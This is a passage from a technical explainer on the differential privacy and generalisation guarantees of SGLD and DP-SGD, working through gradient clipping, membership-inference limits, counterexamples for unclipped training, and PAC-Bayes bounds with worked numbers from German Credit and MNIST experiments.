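The formula for μ² still holds approximately with mini-batches, as long as the separation is small even in the steps that include the record. With batches of b records, a given record is used in only a fraction b/N of the steps, but its gradient then counts for 1/b of the average instead of 1/N, and the two effects cancel. Ge and colleagues proved this result for SGLD with clipped gradients. Their theorem gives an exact guarantee for any finite run, and the simple formula follows in the limit of large N when no single step reveals much.

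When a step reveals much, its contribution to μ² grows exponentially with the squared separation. In the MNIST experiment by Ge and colleagues at β/N ≈ 16, each batch held 64 images and clipping limited gradients to a length of 5. An image in the first batch could produce a separation of 0.77. The simple formula gives less than half of that step's contribution, so Ge and colleagues calculated μ from a fuller formula.

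### The German Credit run

The settings in Wu and colleagues' German Credit experiment supply every number in the formula except G. Both N and β are 400. If the step size starts at 0.2 and halves every five epochs, Ση is about 24.6, so

μ ≈ √(2 × 400 × 24.6)/400 × G ≈ 0.35G

The table gives values at several noise levels, calculated from the formula for steps that use all the records. Wu and colleagues did not report these values.

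| β/N | μ if G = 1 | Highest AUC if G = 1 | μ if G = 10 | Highest AUC if G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.784 | 11.1 | 1.000 |
| 1 (their stated formula) | 0.35 | 0.598 | 3.5 | 0.993 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.531 | 1.1 | 0.784 |
| 0.0025 (β = 1) | 0.02 | 0.505 | 0.18 | 0.549 |

If G is 1, the noise at β/N = 1 keeps the AUC of any attack below about 0.60. The attack on their SGLD model had an AUC of 0.536, which is within this limit, but the attack on their SGD model exceeded it at 0.677. If G is 10, the limit is 0.99, so the noise guarantees almost no protection. Gradients ten times as long need a hundred times the noise variance for the same protection.

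In the more familiar terms of differential privacy, μ = 0.35 corresponds to a privacy budget ε of about 1.3 at δ = 0.00001, and μ = 3.5 corresponds to about 20. With ε = 20, one record could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of several hundred million.

Other details of the experiment raise the AUC limit. Wu and colleagues also state that the step size stayed constant. If so, Ση would be 75 and the limit for G = 1 would be 0.67. With their batches of 32 and the halving schedule, the fuller formula of Ge and colleagues raises μ from 0.35 to 0.40 and the limit from 0.60 to 0.61 when G = 1. When G = 10, a record in one of the first batches could move the weights by four times the standard deviation of the noise, which an observer of every step could hardly miss.

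The guarantee is weaker on IDC, the tissue-image dataset, even though it has a hundred times as many training records as German Credit. In the units of Wu and colleagues' formula, μ² is G² times the sum of their step sizes. This sum is 0.12 on German Credit and 1.2 on IDC, where training took about eighty times as many steps. On IDC, this gives μ ≈ 1.1G and, for G = 1, a highest possible AUC of 0.78 before the penalty for mini-batches. That penalty is severe, because the separation in a first step that includes the record could reach 3.1. Wu and colleagues also measured weaker protection on IDC, which is consistent with this calculation, but a worst-case calculation does not predict how much an actual network leaks.

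### What gradient clipping adds

Nothing in plain SGLD keeps G small. In logistic regression, for example, a record's gradient is its feature vector multiplied by the error in the predicted probability. With 100 features, each scaled to a variance of 1, a typical record's feature vector has a Euclidean length of about 10, so its gradient can be about that long if the model gives the correct label a probability near 0. Outliers can have much longer gradients. In a deep network, the length also depends on the weights, which change during training. A formal guarantee has to cover the longest gradient any possible record could produce, so without a limit on that length, μ has no limit either.

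Gradient clipping fixes G in advance. For example, a gradient of (6, 8) has length 10, and clipping at length 1 shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The algorithm must clip each record's gradient before averaging, because clipping only the average would still let one record dominate it.

Clipping matters most for records that noise protects poorly. Plain SGLD may hide a typical record with short gradients quite well but still expose an unusual one with longer gradients.

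*On Connecting Stochastic Gradient MCMC and Differential Privacy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proves a privacy guarantee for SGLD with every record's gradient clipped, although its abstract describes a standard sampler "without any modification". The algorithm's printed noise variance is also half that needed to sample from the posterior, corresponding to β/N = 2 in the notation used for SGLD above.

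Li and colleagues' main result is that privacy can be guaranteed with larger steps. An earlier analysis by Wang, Fienberg and Smola (2015) guaranteed it only for very small ones. For 50,000 MNIST images, 10,000 steps, gradients of length at most 1 and a privacy budget of 0.1 at δ = 0.00001, that analysis allowed a step size of about 0.0000015. Li and colleagues calculated that a decreasing schedule could start at about 0.1, close to the usual choice for that dataset. The difference comes mainly from calculating more accurately how privacy losses add up over many steps. Their example depends on clipping gradients to length 1. Clipping to length 10 instead would reduce the permitted step size by a factor of 100.

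### How DP-SGD spends its privacy budget

In DP-SGD, the noise and the record's influence on a step are both proportional to η, so the step size cancels out of the separation. Every step then costs the same amount of privacy, however short it is. With the noise written as η√(2/β)·ξ, the totals after K steps are:

| Algorithm | Noise per step | Approximate μ² |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped SGLD | √(2η/β)·ξ | 2G²β·Ση/N² |
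| DP-SGD | η√(2/β)·ξ | 2G²β·K/N² |

Ge and colleagues conclude that SGLD can take many more steps than DP-SGD for the same μ. If the step size at step k is proportional to k^(−0.6), the sum of the step sizes, Ση, grows only as K^0.4 over K steps. In one of their calculations with this schedule, if DP-SGD can take N steps, SGLD can take roughly N^2.5.

SGLD does not get more privacy than DP-SGD from the same noise. At equal β and a step size of 0.01, SGLD adds noise with ten times the standard deviation. If the step size is constant, DP-SGD with a suitable noise level is the same algorithm as clipped SGLD and has the same privacy guarantee. The extra steps that SGLD can take are also very short, because the target for μ fixes the sum of the step sizes, Ση.

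The two algorithms differ mainly in how they distribute the privacy loss when step sizes decrease. Under the halving schedule for German Credit, SGLD with clipping would incur about half of its total μ² in the first five epochs and less than 2% in the last five, whereas DP-SGD would incur a sixth in each of the six stages. Late in training, SGLD adds more noise relative to the size of the update, which makes those steps more private but also less precise.

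### Bounds without clipping

Wu and colleagues wanted a guarantee for SGLD without clipping. They considered an ideal attacker who calculates the probability that a record is a member, and they defined leakage as the amount by which this probability exceeds the share of members the attacker expected beforehand. If it does not exceed that share, the leakage is zero. Their theorem states that the expected leakage for any record is at most

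B(e^(2B) − 1)/4 + a convergence term

Here B is an upper limit on the loss of any possible record under any weights SGLD might produce. The convergence term accounts for the difference between a finite run and the true posterior, and it shrinks as the run gets longer, provided the step sizes decrease suitably. The theorem gives only this term's order of magnitude, so nobody can calculate its value for a particular run.

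The first term comes from comparing the posterior with and without one record. At the posterior temperature, adding a record multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by e^(−l), where l is the record's loss at that setting. The probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. If losses lie between −B and B, these two steps together change any probability by a factor of at most e^(2B). The average loss on the record can then change by at most B(e^(2B) − 1), and a further step in the proof divides this bound by 4.

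If an attacker starts with even odds, leakage cannot exceed 0.5, because a probability cannot rise from 0.5 to more than 1. The first term alone reaches 0.5 when B is about 0.68, so the bound is uninformative unless every possible loss is below that value. A model that gives both labels a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, on every record, so its bound is 0.52 even though it has learned nothing and leaks nothing. A misclassified record has at least this loss, so a single mistake makes the bound uninformative, and the SGLD model misclassified about a quarter of the German Credit test records.

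A simpler argument also bounds the leakage, without comparing posteriors. A classification loss is never negative, so the score that Wu and colleagues use to limit leakage cannot exceed B, and their inequality then gives a bound of B/4. The theorem improves on this only when B is below about 0.35, which would require the model to give the correct label of every possible record a probability of at least 0.71.

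More training data does not tighten the bound, because N does not appear in the first term. Each record contributes one factor of e^(−l) regardless of how many others there are, and the proof allows for the worst case, in which the other records have no effect on the weights. The theorem therefore cannot explain the drop in leakage that Wu and colleagues measured. They also show that a differentially private variant of SGLD leaks at most ε/4, with probability 1 − δ. If a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training set, that bound is vacuous once the privacy budget ε reaches 2. Unlike B, however, ε is something the designer can control if the algorithm clips its gradients.

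*Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* takes an approach closer to the one-step calculation. It assumes that no gradient is longer than L and limits the Rényi divergence of order λ between the final weights trained with and without one record:

D_λ ≤ λL²·Ση / n²

where n is the number of training records. The divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 and means μ apart is λμ²/2. Substituting the formula for μ² gives the same expression when β = 1, the noise level the theorem assumes. At the posterior temperature, the right-hand side would be n times larger. The privacy cost of order 1/n² that the paper reports is therefore a cost of order 1/n at β = N, if Ση stays fixed.

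The bound on gradient length is a serious assumption, since the algorithm does not clip. The proof also requires each record to enter each batch independently with a fixed probability. The noise, measured by σ² = 2b²/(ηL²), must be at least 0.53, and a second condition limits how large σ² can be for a given order λ. With batches of 32 from 400 records, σ² has to be below about 11.5 for any order of 1 or more, but at L = 1 and η = 0.2 it is 10,240. A larger L does not solve the problem, because no single value satisfies both conditions throughout the halving schedule. More noise should only help privacy, so the second condition comes from the method of proof and not from a real leak. Still, the theorem as stated does not cover the German Credit settings, even if the noise is raised to β = 1.

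### From a noise level to a limit on attacks

A privacy budget is hard to interpret, so recent work converts the noise directly into a limit on membership inference. Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks*, derived a formula for DP-SGD. It uses the sampling rate p = b/N, the number of steps T and the noise multiplier σ. The multiplier is the standard deviation of the noise on the summed gradients of a batch, divided by the clipping length. The attacker's advantage is at most

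erf(p√T / (√2·σ)) + an error term

where erf is the error function, a standard function closely related to Φ. Suppose a designer wants no attack to be right more than 51% of the time after 5,000 steps. The formula then requires p ≈ 0.00035σ. With 100,000 records and σ = 2, that allows batches of about 70.

The formula also applies to clipped SGLD with a constant step size, where σ = (b/G)·√(2/(ηβ)). On German Credit with G = 1 and a constant η of 0.2, σ is 5.06 and the advantage is at most 0.24, ignoring the error term. An attacker starting from even odds would therefore be right at most 62% of the time. Lowering that limit to 51% would require about 150 times the noise variance, which means β/N ≈ 0.007.

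The error term arises because Cherubin and colleagues replace a mixture of many normal distributions, one for each possible pattern of batches, with a single normal distribution. At a sampling rate of 0.001, their formula differed from a slower numerical method by at most 0.01 for σ of 1 or more and up to 50 epochs. The difference was large for σ below 1, and they advise against using the formula there. The sampling rate on German Credit is 0.08, which is 80 times the rate they tested, so 62% is only an approximation.

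A limit on the advantage also restricts attackers who avoid false accusations. The share of members they identify cannot exceed the advantage plus the share of non-members they wrongly accuse. In one example from Cherubin and colleagues, an attacker who wrongly accuses 1% of non-members can so identify at most 3.8% of members. Using the full trade-off between missed members and false accusations lowers that limit to 1.2%.

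Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, removed the error term. They analysed a version of DP-SGD in which every record takes part exactly once per epoch, at a randomly chosen step. With M steps per epoch and E epochs, no attack can have an accuracy above

1/2 + (1/4)·√((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1)

if members and non-members are equally likely. With M = 100, E = 10 and σ = 1.737, the limit is 0.55. The exponential explains why mini-batches with too little noise are dangerous. At σ = 5, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is about 0.041, almost the same as 1/σ². At σ = 0.5 it is 54, while 1/σ² is only 4.

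Ertan and van Dijk also tested how close real attacks come to the limit. They trained 150 pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the settings above. The networks in each pair differed only in whether they had trained on one mislabelled photograph. The attack's accuracy was 0.513, close to guessing and well below the limit of 0.55. The variation in attack score between pairs of runs was 62 times the average change caused by the photograph.

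They then built a linear model in which the chosen record pushes the weights in the same direction every time it appears. The attack on this model reached 0.533 (standard error 0.007), and the best possible attack would reach 0.539. Some models can therefore leak almost as much as the limit allows, though ordinary networks may leak much less. In both tests the attacker saw only the final model, so hiding the intermediate weights does not always reduce the leakage much.

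## Whether the protection lasts through a long training run

The bound on a training run's privacy loss adds up what each step can reveal, so it grows for as long as training continues. This matters little early on, because a few small steps reveal little about any record with a small gradient. But an SGLD run that has converged produces a sample from the Bayesian posterior, which can be private no matter how long the run took.

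Most networks, including those of Wu and colleagues, stop somewhere in between. Their weight decay was too weak to erase the starting value of a weight that the data did not affect, whereas a true posterior sample does not depend on starting values.

### Guarantees for the start and the end

*Privacy for Free* (Wang, Fienberg and Smola, 2015) gives one privacy guarantee for the early phase of training and another for the late phase. The early-phase guarantee adds up the privacy loss over all steps, so it holds even if an attacker sees every intermediate set of weights. However, its bound on that loss is loose, so it requires SGLD to take very small steps. For the German Credit settings, with gradient norms of at most 1 and a privacy budget of ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001, the step size would have to be below about 0.0000001, whereas Wu and colleagues started at 0.001.

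The privacy guarantee for the posterior does not depend on the number of training steps. Suppose the log-probability of any record lies between −B and B for every setting of the weights. Adding or removing one record then changes any posterior probability by a factor of at most e^(2B), as in the proof by Wu and colleagues. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so the factor is at most e^(4B), and releasing one sample satisfies strict differential privacy with ε = 4B.

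For a classifier with losses between 0 and B, adding or removing a record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^B. Replacing a record does both, so the factor is at most e^(2B), and ε = 2B. If the model never gives the correct label a probability below 0.01, then B is about 4.6 and ε is about 9.2. Replacing one record could therefore still change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 10,000.

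Wang and colleagues obtain a smaller ε by multiplying the log-likelihood by ε/(4B), which is equivalent to sampling at β/N = ε/(4B). With the classifier's tighter constant, ε = 1 requires β/N ≈ 0.11. They also calculated how this affects the variance of the estimate for well-behaved models with few parameters and plenty of data, conditions that deep networks do not meet. The variance is 1 + N/β times that of the best estimator, so it is twice as large at the posterior temperature and about ten times as large at β/N = 0.11.

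An approximate sample also has a guarantee, but the approximation must be very good. If the sampler's distribution is within distance γ of the posterior, ε stays the same and δ becomes (1 + e^ε)γ. To keep δ at 0.00001, γ must be about 0.000003 when ε = 1, and about one billionth when ε = 9.2.

A user has no practical way to confirm that a network is this close. Heller and Fetaya (2021), in *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?*, cite a convergence bound for non-convex problems in which the number of steps is proportional to e^(32LR²), where R is the radius of the non-convex region and L measures how sharply the log-density can vary. Even when LR² = 1, this factor is about 8 × 10¹³. Fewer steps may be enough in practice, but the bound does not guarantee it.

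### A private posterior can have an exposed path to it

Heller and Fetaya proved that neither guarantee extends to the middle of training. For any δ below 0.5, any ε, however small, and any ε′, however large, they can construct a problem in which a posterior sample is (ε, δ)-differentially private but SGLD, stopped at a particular step, is not (ε′, δ)-differentially private.

The model has a single weight w and predicts y as wx, with a Gaussian prior on w centred at zero. One dataset consists of N identical records on the line y = cx. The other replaces one of these with a record on the same line but half as far from the origin. The replacement still pulls w towards c, but only a quarter as strongly.

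SGLD processes one record at a time, in an order shuffled once at the start. The weight begins near zero, and each step closes a small fraction of its remaining distance to c. In the run with the replacement record, one step per epoch closes only about a quarter of the usual fraction, so this run falls behind by roughly 1/N of the remaining distance.

Whether an attacker can see the lag depends on the random spread of w. The spread from the random starting value shrinks at the same rate as the distance to c, until the injected noise becomes the main source of spread. Heller and Fetaya examine the moment when the two sources are about equal. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the sizes are:

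| | Difference between the means | Spread of w | Difference ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped midway | c/N^1.5 | 1/N^0.5 | c/N |
| Posterior | c/N² | 1/N^0.5 | c/N^1.5 |

Now let c grow as N^1.25. The ratio for the posterior is N^(−0.25), which approaches zero as N grows, while the ratio midway is N^0.25, which grows without limit. At the midway point, an attacker can tell the two datasets apart by checking whether w is above its average for the original dataset, which happens half the time with the original dataset and almost never with the other one.

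In Heller and Fetaya's numerical example, N is 17,864,389 and a sample from the posterior satisfies a privacy budget of 0.5 at δ = 0.001. After 48 epochs, SGLD does not satisfy even a budget of 38, which would allow probabilities to change by a factor of 3 × 10¹⁶. If the run continued until SGLD converged to the posterior, the lag would shrink faster than the spread and the protection would return.

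The failure in this example comes from very large gradients. The first gradients are proportional to c, and nothing clips them. With c = N^1.25 and N as above, the true slope would be about 1.2 billion, although the prior is centred at zero with a standard deviation of 0.7. The loss is quadratic, so the complicated loss surfaces of neural networks play no part in the failure.

The proof also assumes that y/x is close to c for every permitted record, which keeps the posterior private but requires knowing the approximate answer in advance. Heller and Fetaya show that a private procedure for removing outliers can replace this assumption without removing the leak. They use a fixed order of records to simplify the proof and expect random batches to behave similarly. The example rules out a general guarantee for unclipped SGLD, but its gradients are so extreme that it is weak evidence of how much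 an ordinary network leaks.

### Releasing only the final weights

The step-by-step limit assumes the attacker sees the weights after every step, but most users release only the finished model. Later steps can then obscure the information about the training data that earlier steps left in the weights.

Suppose a model estimates one number w from 400 records between −1 and 1, with a loss of (w − x)²/2 on each record x. Every step uses all the records, with η = 0.2 and β = 400. Changing one record from −1 to 1 moves the average by 0.005. Each step moves w a fifth of the way to the average, so the effect of earlier steps, including their noise, shrinks to 80% of its size.

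The change in the mean of w never exceeds 0.005, while the noise builds up to a standard deviation of 0.053. The separation (the change divided by the noise) therefore stays below 0.095 however long training lasts. For an attacker who saw every step, however, the separation would be 1 after 1,000 steps and 3.2 after 10,000.

Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, proved a general version of this result for training with full gradients. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction by at least some amount λ > 0. The starting weights must come from a particular normal distribution, and the step size must be small relative to the greatest curvature. If no record's gradient is longer than G, the Rényi divergence of order α between the final weights with and without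 a changed record is at most

(4αG²β / (λN²)) · (1 − e^(−λΣη/2))

The step-by-step bound, αG²β·Ση/N², keeps growing as training continues. The new bound starts out twice as large but becomes smaller once λΣη passes about 3.2.

In the proof, the changed record adds to the divergence at a constant rate, while the noise removes it at a rate that rises with the divergence already present, so the total levels off where the two rates balance. In an example from Chourasia and colleagues with 5,000 records, β/N = 0.5, λ = 1 and α = 10, their bound levels off at 0.016, whereas the step-by-step limit reaches 0.08 after 1,000 steps and 0.8 after 10,000. They also constructed a problem with squared loss in which the actual divergence is at least a quarter of their bound, so no bound that holds in general could be far lower.

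A bound that levels off can still be too high to be useful. In logistic regression at the posterior temperature, if a prior with variance 1 is the only guaranteed source of strong convexity, λ = 1/N, so the bound levels off at 4αG². For G = 1, this is the divergence between two normal distributions about 2.8 standard deviations apart, which an attacker could distinguish with an AUC of 0.98. With 400 records, the bound would improve on the step-by-step limit only after Ση passed about 1,280, but Ση was about 25 in the German Credit run under the halving schedule.

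#### Mini-batches and weaker convexity

*Differential Privacy Guarantees for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* states the same bound for mini-batches, but its proof has a gap. Ye and Shokri (2022) point out in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* that the proof reuses a constant that Chourasia and colleagues had derived only for full gradients. The constant comes from a log-Sobolev inequality, which controls how quickly noise reduces the divergence. With random mini-batches, the weights follow a mixture of distributions, one for each possible sequence of batches, and the constant is not guaranteed to hold for the mixture.

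The flawed paper also reports 70.3% accuracy for logistic regression on CIFAR-10 image features, compared with 68.0% for DP-SGD at the same stated budget of ε = 1. Without a valid proof, the two methods may not have provided equal privacy.

Ye and Shokri proved a different bound for mini-batches, again for smooth and strongly convex losses. When a batch leaves out the changed record, the two runs apply the same update and then add noise, which can only make them harder to tell apart. Choosing batches at random adds protection because the attacker does not know when the record was used.

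One of their examples has 50 records, batches of two, λ = 1 and very strong noise, at β/N = 0.005. For α = 10, their bound levels off at about 0.016, while the step-by-step bound reaches 0.2 after 100 epochs. Applying the full-gradient proof directly to batches of two gives a bound of 10, so the choice of proof makes a large difference even between bounds that level off.

Altschuler and Talwar (2022) proved in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* that privacy loss stops growing after a short initial period even without strong convexity, as long as the losses are smooth and convex and training keeps the weights inside a bounded region. They also determined the privacy loss to within a constant factor for a wide range of settings.

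Convexity matters here because, with a small enough step size, a gradient step on a smooth convex loss never moves two sets of weights further apart. If the region has diameter D, two runs are at most D apart, and the noise from enough recent steps can hide that difference regardless of the earlier steps. Counting more recent steps hides the difference better but also includes more leakage about the record, and balancing the two gives a squared separation of order DGβ/N.

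At the posterior temperature, this limit is of the order of DG, which does not depend on the number of records. The posterior guarantee of 4B and the logistic regression limit of 4αG² do not depend on it either. More data alone does not improve any of these worst-case limits if β rises in proportion to N.

These results are compatible with Heller and Fetaya's counterexample. Its quadratic loss brings the two runs closer together, but its gradients have no fixed upper limit. If w stays between 0 and c, the bound of Chourasia and colleagues levels off on the order of c²/N, while the leakage in the counterexample is on the order of c²/N². The privacy loss stops growing in both calculations, but a large enough c can make it arbitrarily high.

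### Losses that are not convex

Neural networks lack this protection because their loss surfaces are not convex. A loss surface can have two valleys separated by a ridge, and a record used early in training may influence which valley the weights enter. If the later noise is too weak to carry the weights over the ridge, the final weights will still reflect that record's influence.

*Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) presents what it describes as the first bound that levels off for a non-convex variant of noisy SGD. In *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, Chien and Li (2024) proved such a bound for losses that need not be convex or smooth. Their proof still requires the weights to stay in a bounded region and the gradient to be Hölder continuous, meaning that the change in the gradient between two sets of weights is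 at most a constant times some power of the distance between them.

In a bounded region, the last step alone provides such a limit. Two runs at most D apart before that step are at most D + 2ηG apart after its gradient update, and the step then adds fresh noise. For D = 10, G = 1, η = 0.2 and β = 400, the separation can be no more than about 330, regardless of the loss or the number of steps. This limit is useless, because an attacker is almost never wrong even at a separation of 10. A user needs to know the level at which a better bound settles for their own network.

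*It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which the final weights from DP-SGD leak as much as the theoretical limit for releasing the weights after every step. Keeping the intermediate weights secret therefore cannot guarantee better privacy for every loss. This does not contradict Chien and Li, whose bound depends on properties of the loss and the region and may stay above the limit for releasing every step's weights throughout a run of practical length.

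#### Attacks on the final model

*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) uses attacks to study a question the proofs leave open, which is whether hiding the intermediate weights improves privacy for non-convex problems. Its attacker knows the network's architecture, the loss, the starting weights and every record except the one in question, but sees only the final weights. This is a demanding test, since few real attackers would know so much.

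Heller and Fetaya ran a similar audit on SGLD itself. They trained LeNet5, a small image-recognition network, on the MNIST digits with batches of four and the usual SGLD update, so β/N = 1. To create a record that would stand out, they altered one image until a group of trained networks all misclassified it, but kept its original label. They then trained networks with and without this image, and used a simple classifier to try to tell the two sets of networks apart from the probabilities each network assigned to particular labels.

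Heller and Fetaya used 500 networks to train the classifier and another 500 to test it, repeating the test for each epoch. From its error rates, they calculated a lower bound on the privacy budget with 90% confidence. With this many networks, even a perfect classifier could not have given a bound above 4.89. A bound of 3 corresponds to a classifier that is right about 95% of the time. They concluded that SGLD can produce non-private networks. Their evidence concerns one deliberately unusual image, so it does not show how much a typical digit leaks.

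The audit was repeated with gradients clipped at length 0.2, using 200 networks to train the classifier and 200 to test it. The attack revealed no breach, but the networks' accuracy peaked at 90.6%, about 8 percentage points lower than without clipping. Since an attack can fail for reasons other than good privacy, a privacy guarantee for the clipped networks still requires a proof.

### What a user can claim after stopping early

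If a deep network is trained with unclipped SGLD and stopped before convergence, the noise alone does not guarantee differential privacy. The posterior guarantee applies only after convergence, and the step-by-step guarantee requires a limit on gradient length. Researchers can test particular attacks, but even if those perform poorly, a stronger attack might still succeed.

With gradient clipping, the user can claim the step-by-step privacy guarantee whenever training stops, even if the loss is not convex and the intermediate weights are public. Keeping those weights secret may improve privacy for a deep network, but claiming a smaller privacy budget requires a proof that it holds for that network.

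Shrinking the step sizes quickly enough can also stop the privacy loss from growing indefinitely. If the German Credit run had continued to halve its step size every five epochs forever, Ση would have approached 25, only slightly above the 24.6 it had already reached. With full gradients clipped at length G, the separation would never have exceeded about 0.35G. However, such a schedule also limits how far the weights can travel. The usual conditions for SGLD to reach the posterior require step sizes that shrink towards zero but have an infinite sum, which makes the step-by-step limit grow forever.

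Heller and Fetaya do not count the algorithm with clipping as SGLD, because clipping changes the gradients and it is unclear whether the weights still converge to the posterior. A user who clips therefore can't also rely on SGLD's guarantee of convergence to the posterior.

The results for convex losses can still help a user who trains only the last layer of a network on private data and keeps the other layers fixed, perhaps after training them on public data. Training the last layer is then logistic regression on the features that the fixed layers produce. To meet the conditions of their theorem, Ye and Shokri add a squared penalty on the weights to make the loss strongly convex, limit the length of each feature vector to make the loss smooth, and clip each record's gradient before adding the gradient of the penalty. The user can then calculate a privacy budget that levels off, as long as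 they release only the final weights.

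## How noise limits the gap between training and test error

Differential privacy limits how much the final weights depend on any single record, but a proof about the generalisation gap has to bound how much they depend on the whole training set.

If someone fixes the weights before seeing any data, the training error is an ordinary sample average. With 400 records, there is at most a 5% chance that it falls more than 0.061 below the true error, which is the error expected on new records. Training breaks this guarantee because it selects weights that happen to suit those 400 records.

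PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") restores a guarantee by adding a penalty for the dependence. Choose any distribution over weights before seeing the data and call it the prior. Let KL be the divergence of the distribution of trained weights from this prior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

average gap ≤ √((KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2N))

where the average is over the randomness of training. With N = 400 and δ = 0.05, a divergence of 10 limits the gap to 0.13, a divergence of 100 limits it to 0.36, and a divergence of about 800 makes the bound vacuous. Noise helps because it spreads the trained weights out. A single fixed set of weights has infinite divergence from a bell curve.

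### Bounds that add up the gradients

One way to limit the divergence is to compare SGLD with a reference process that has the same starting distribution and the same noise but no gradients. The reference never uses the data, so its final distribution can serve as the prior. At each step, the gradient g shifts the mean of the weights by ηg, while the noise has variance 2η/β in every direction. The divergence from that step is βη‖g‖²/4, and the whole run gives

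KL ≤ (β/4) · Σ η‖g‖²

Ge and colleagues derive this form of the bound, following an approach from *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2018). The German Credit run has β = 400 and step sizes that sum to 24.6. With these settings, the divergence would be 2,460 and the limit a vacuous 1.75 if every gradient had length 1, but 25 and 0.19 if every gradient had length 0.1.

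The sum keeps growing after the loss levels off, because the noise keeps pushing the weights uphill and the gradients keep pulling them back. Suppose each weight contributes w²/2 to the loss. In the long run its variance is about 1/β, so its squared gradient also averages 1/β. Each weight then adds 1/4 to the divergence per unit of Ση, regardless of the noise level. With 1,000 such weights, the divergence would reach about 6,000 over a run as long as the one on German Credit. The bound therefore grows with training time and the number of weights.

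Weight decay can stop the bound from growing over time by discounting earlier gradients exponentially, but the bound still depends on the size of the gradients. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) used random parts of the training data to construct priors that can lie closer to the trained weights.

*Non-convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky, 2017) bounds the distance between SGLD's distribution and the Gibbs posterior, then bounds the Gibbs posterior's gap between training and test error. Harel and colleagues point out that this approach works only after very long training and can depend exponentially on the number of weights.

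Some later bounds do not grow with training time but contain a factor that is exponential in β. In a bound by Li, Luo and Qiao (2020), the factor is e^(4βC), where C is an upper limit on the loss. Even with β = 4 and C = ln 2, this factor is 65,536.

### A limit that holds at any time

The bound of Harel and colleagues uses the initial distribution of the weights as the prior. It does not depend on the training time, the gradients or the number of weights.

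The first step is a version of the second law of thermodynamics. Applying the same training update to two distributions over weights cannot increase the divergence between them, and the update leaves the Gibbs posterior unchanged. The divergence of the current weight distribution from the Gibbs posterior therefore never increases during training, even if it never reaches zero.

The second step converts this into a limit on the divergence from the prior. If Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of the Gibbs posterior sum to 1, then

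ln(Gibbs(w)/prior(w)) = −βL(w) − ln Z

Let L₀ be the mean training loss at initialisation and L_t the mean at time t. The weights start from the prior, so their initial divergence from the Gibbs posterior is βL₀ + ln Z. At time t,

KL(weights‖prior) = KL(weights‖Gibbs) − βL_t − ln Z ≤ (βL₀ + ln Z) − βL_t − ln Z = β(L₀ − L_t)

The constant Z, which nobody can calculate for a neural network, cancels. The loss is never negative, so the divergence is at most βL₀.

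The last step puts this limit into the PAC-Bayes formula:

average gap ≤ √((βL₀ + ln(1/δ)) / (2N))

The paper's abstract gives a looser version of the bound, with N in place of 2N. The bound can limit the gap in an error measure other than the training loss, such as the classification error of a network trained on the logarithmic loss.

A network that starts by giving both labels a probability of one half has L₀ = ln 2. For N = 400 and δ = 0.05, the limits are:

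| β/N | β | Limit on the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.085 |

The limit on the gap between training and test error cannot fall below 0.061, its value when the weights ignore the data. At the posterior temperature, the limit is 0.59 for any dataset size, because βL₀ grows in proportion to the number of training records, N. At that temperature, the divergence can reach N ln 2, or one bit per training record, which is enough to store every label in a two-class dataset.

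The noise in Wu and colleagues' stated formula, β/N = 1, is therefore too weak for this bound to explain their results. Even their SGD network on German Credit had a gap of only 0.266, far below the limit of 0.59. When Harel and colleagues tested MNIST with the digits divided into two classes, the limit at β/N = 1 was 0.60 and the measured gap was 0.012.

In the version with L₀ − L_t, the limit also depends on how far training has lowered the loss. If the mean training loss at β = 400 had fallen only from 0.69 to 0.40, the limit would be 0.39 instead of 0.59. Strong noise and incomplete fitting both lower the limit, so the bound does not rule out that SGLD narrows the gap just by fitting the training data less closely.

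### When the limit applies

The proof covers continuous training, with infinitely small steps and exact gradients. SGLD with a constant step size settles into a distribution other than the Gibbs posterior, whose exact form is usually unknown. The argument also works for discrete steps if someone can find a suitable long-run distribution. One way to guarantee such a distribution is to accept or reject each proposed step by a rule that preserves the Gibbs posterior, but SGLD normally omits this rule.

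The noise must also be equally strong in every direction. Mini-batch noise is not, and it may be absent in some directions. The weights could then concentrate in a thin region to which the prior gives zero probability, which would make the divergence infinite.

The weight decay must match the initial distribution. If the weights start from a normal distribution with variance 1/λ, training must pull each weight towards zero with strength λ/β. Otherwise, every weight adds to the divergence. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the weights start with variance 0.01 but the weight decay corresponds to a prior with variance 1. Each weight then adds about 1.8, so around 440 weights would make the bound vacuous for 400 records. Harel and colleagues suggest setting the weight decay separately for each parameter, so that only the mismatched ones add to the bound.

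The limit of 0.59 applies to the average over many training runs. A version for a single run replaces L₀ with the highest possible loss at initialisation. With normally distributed starting weights, the logarithmic loss can be unbounded, so the single-run version needs a capped loss.

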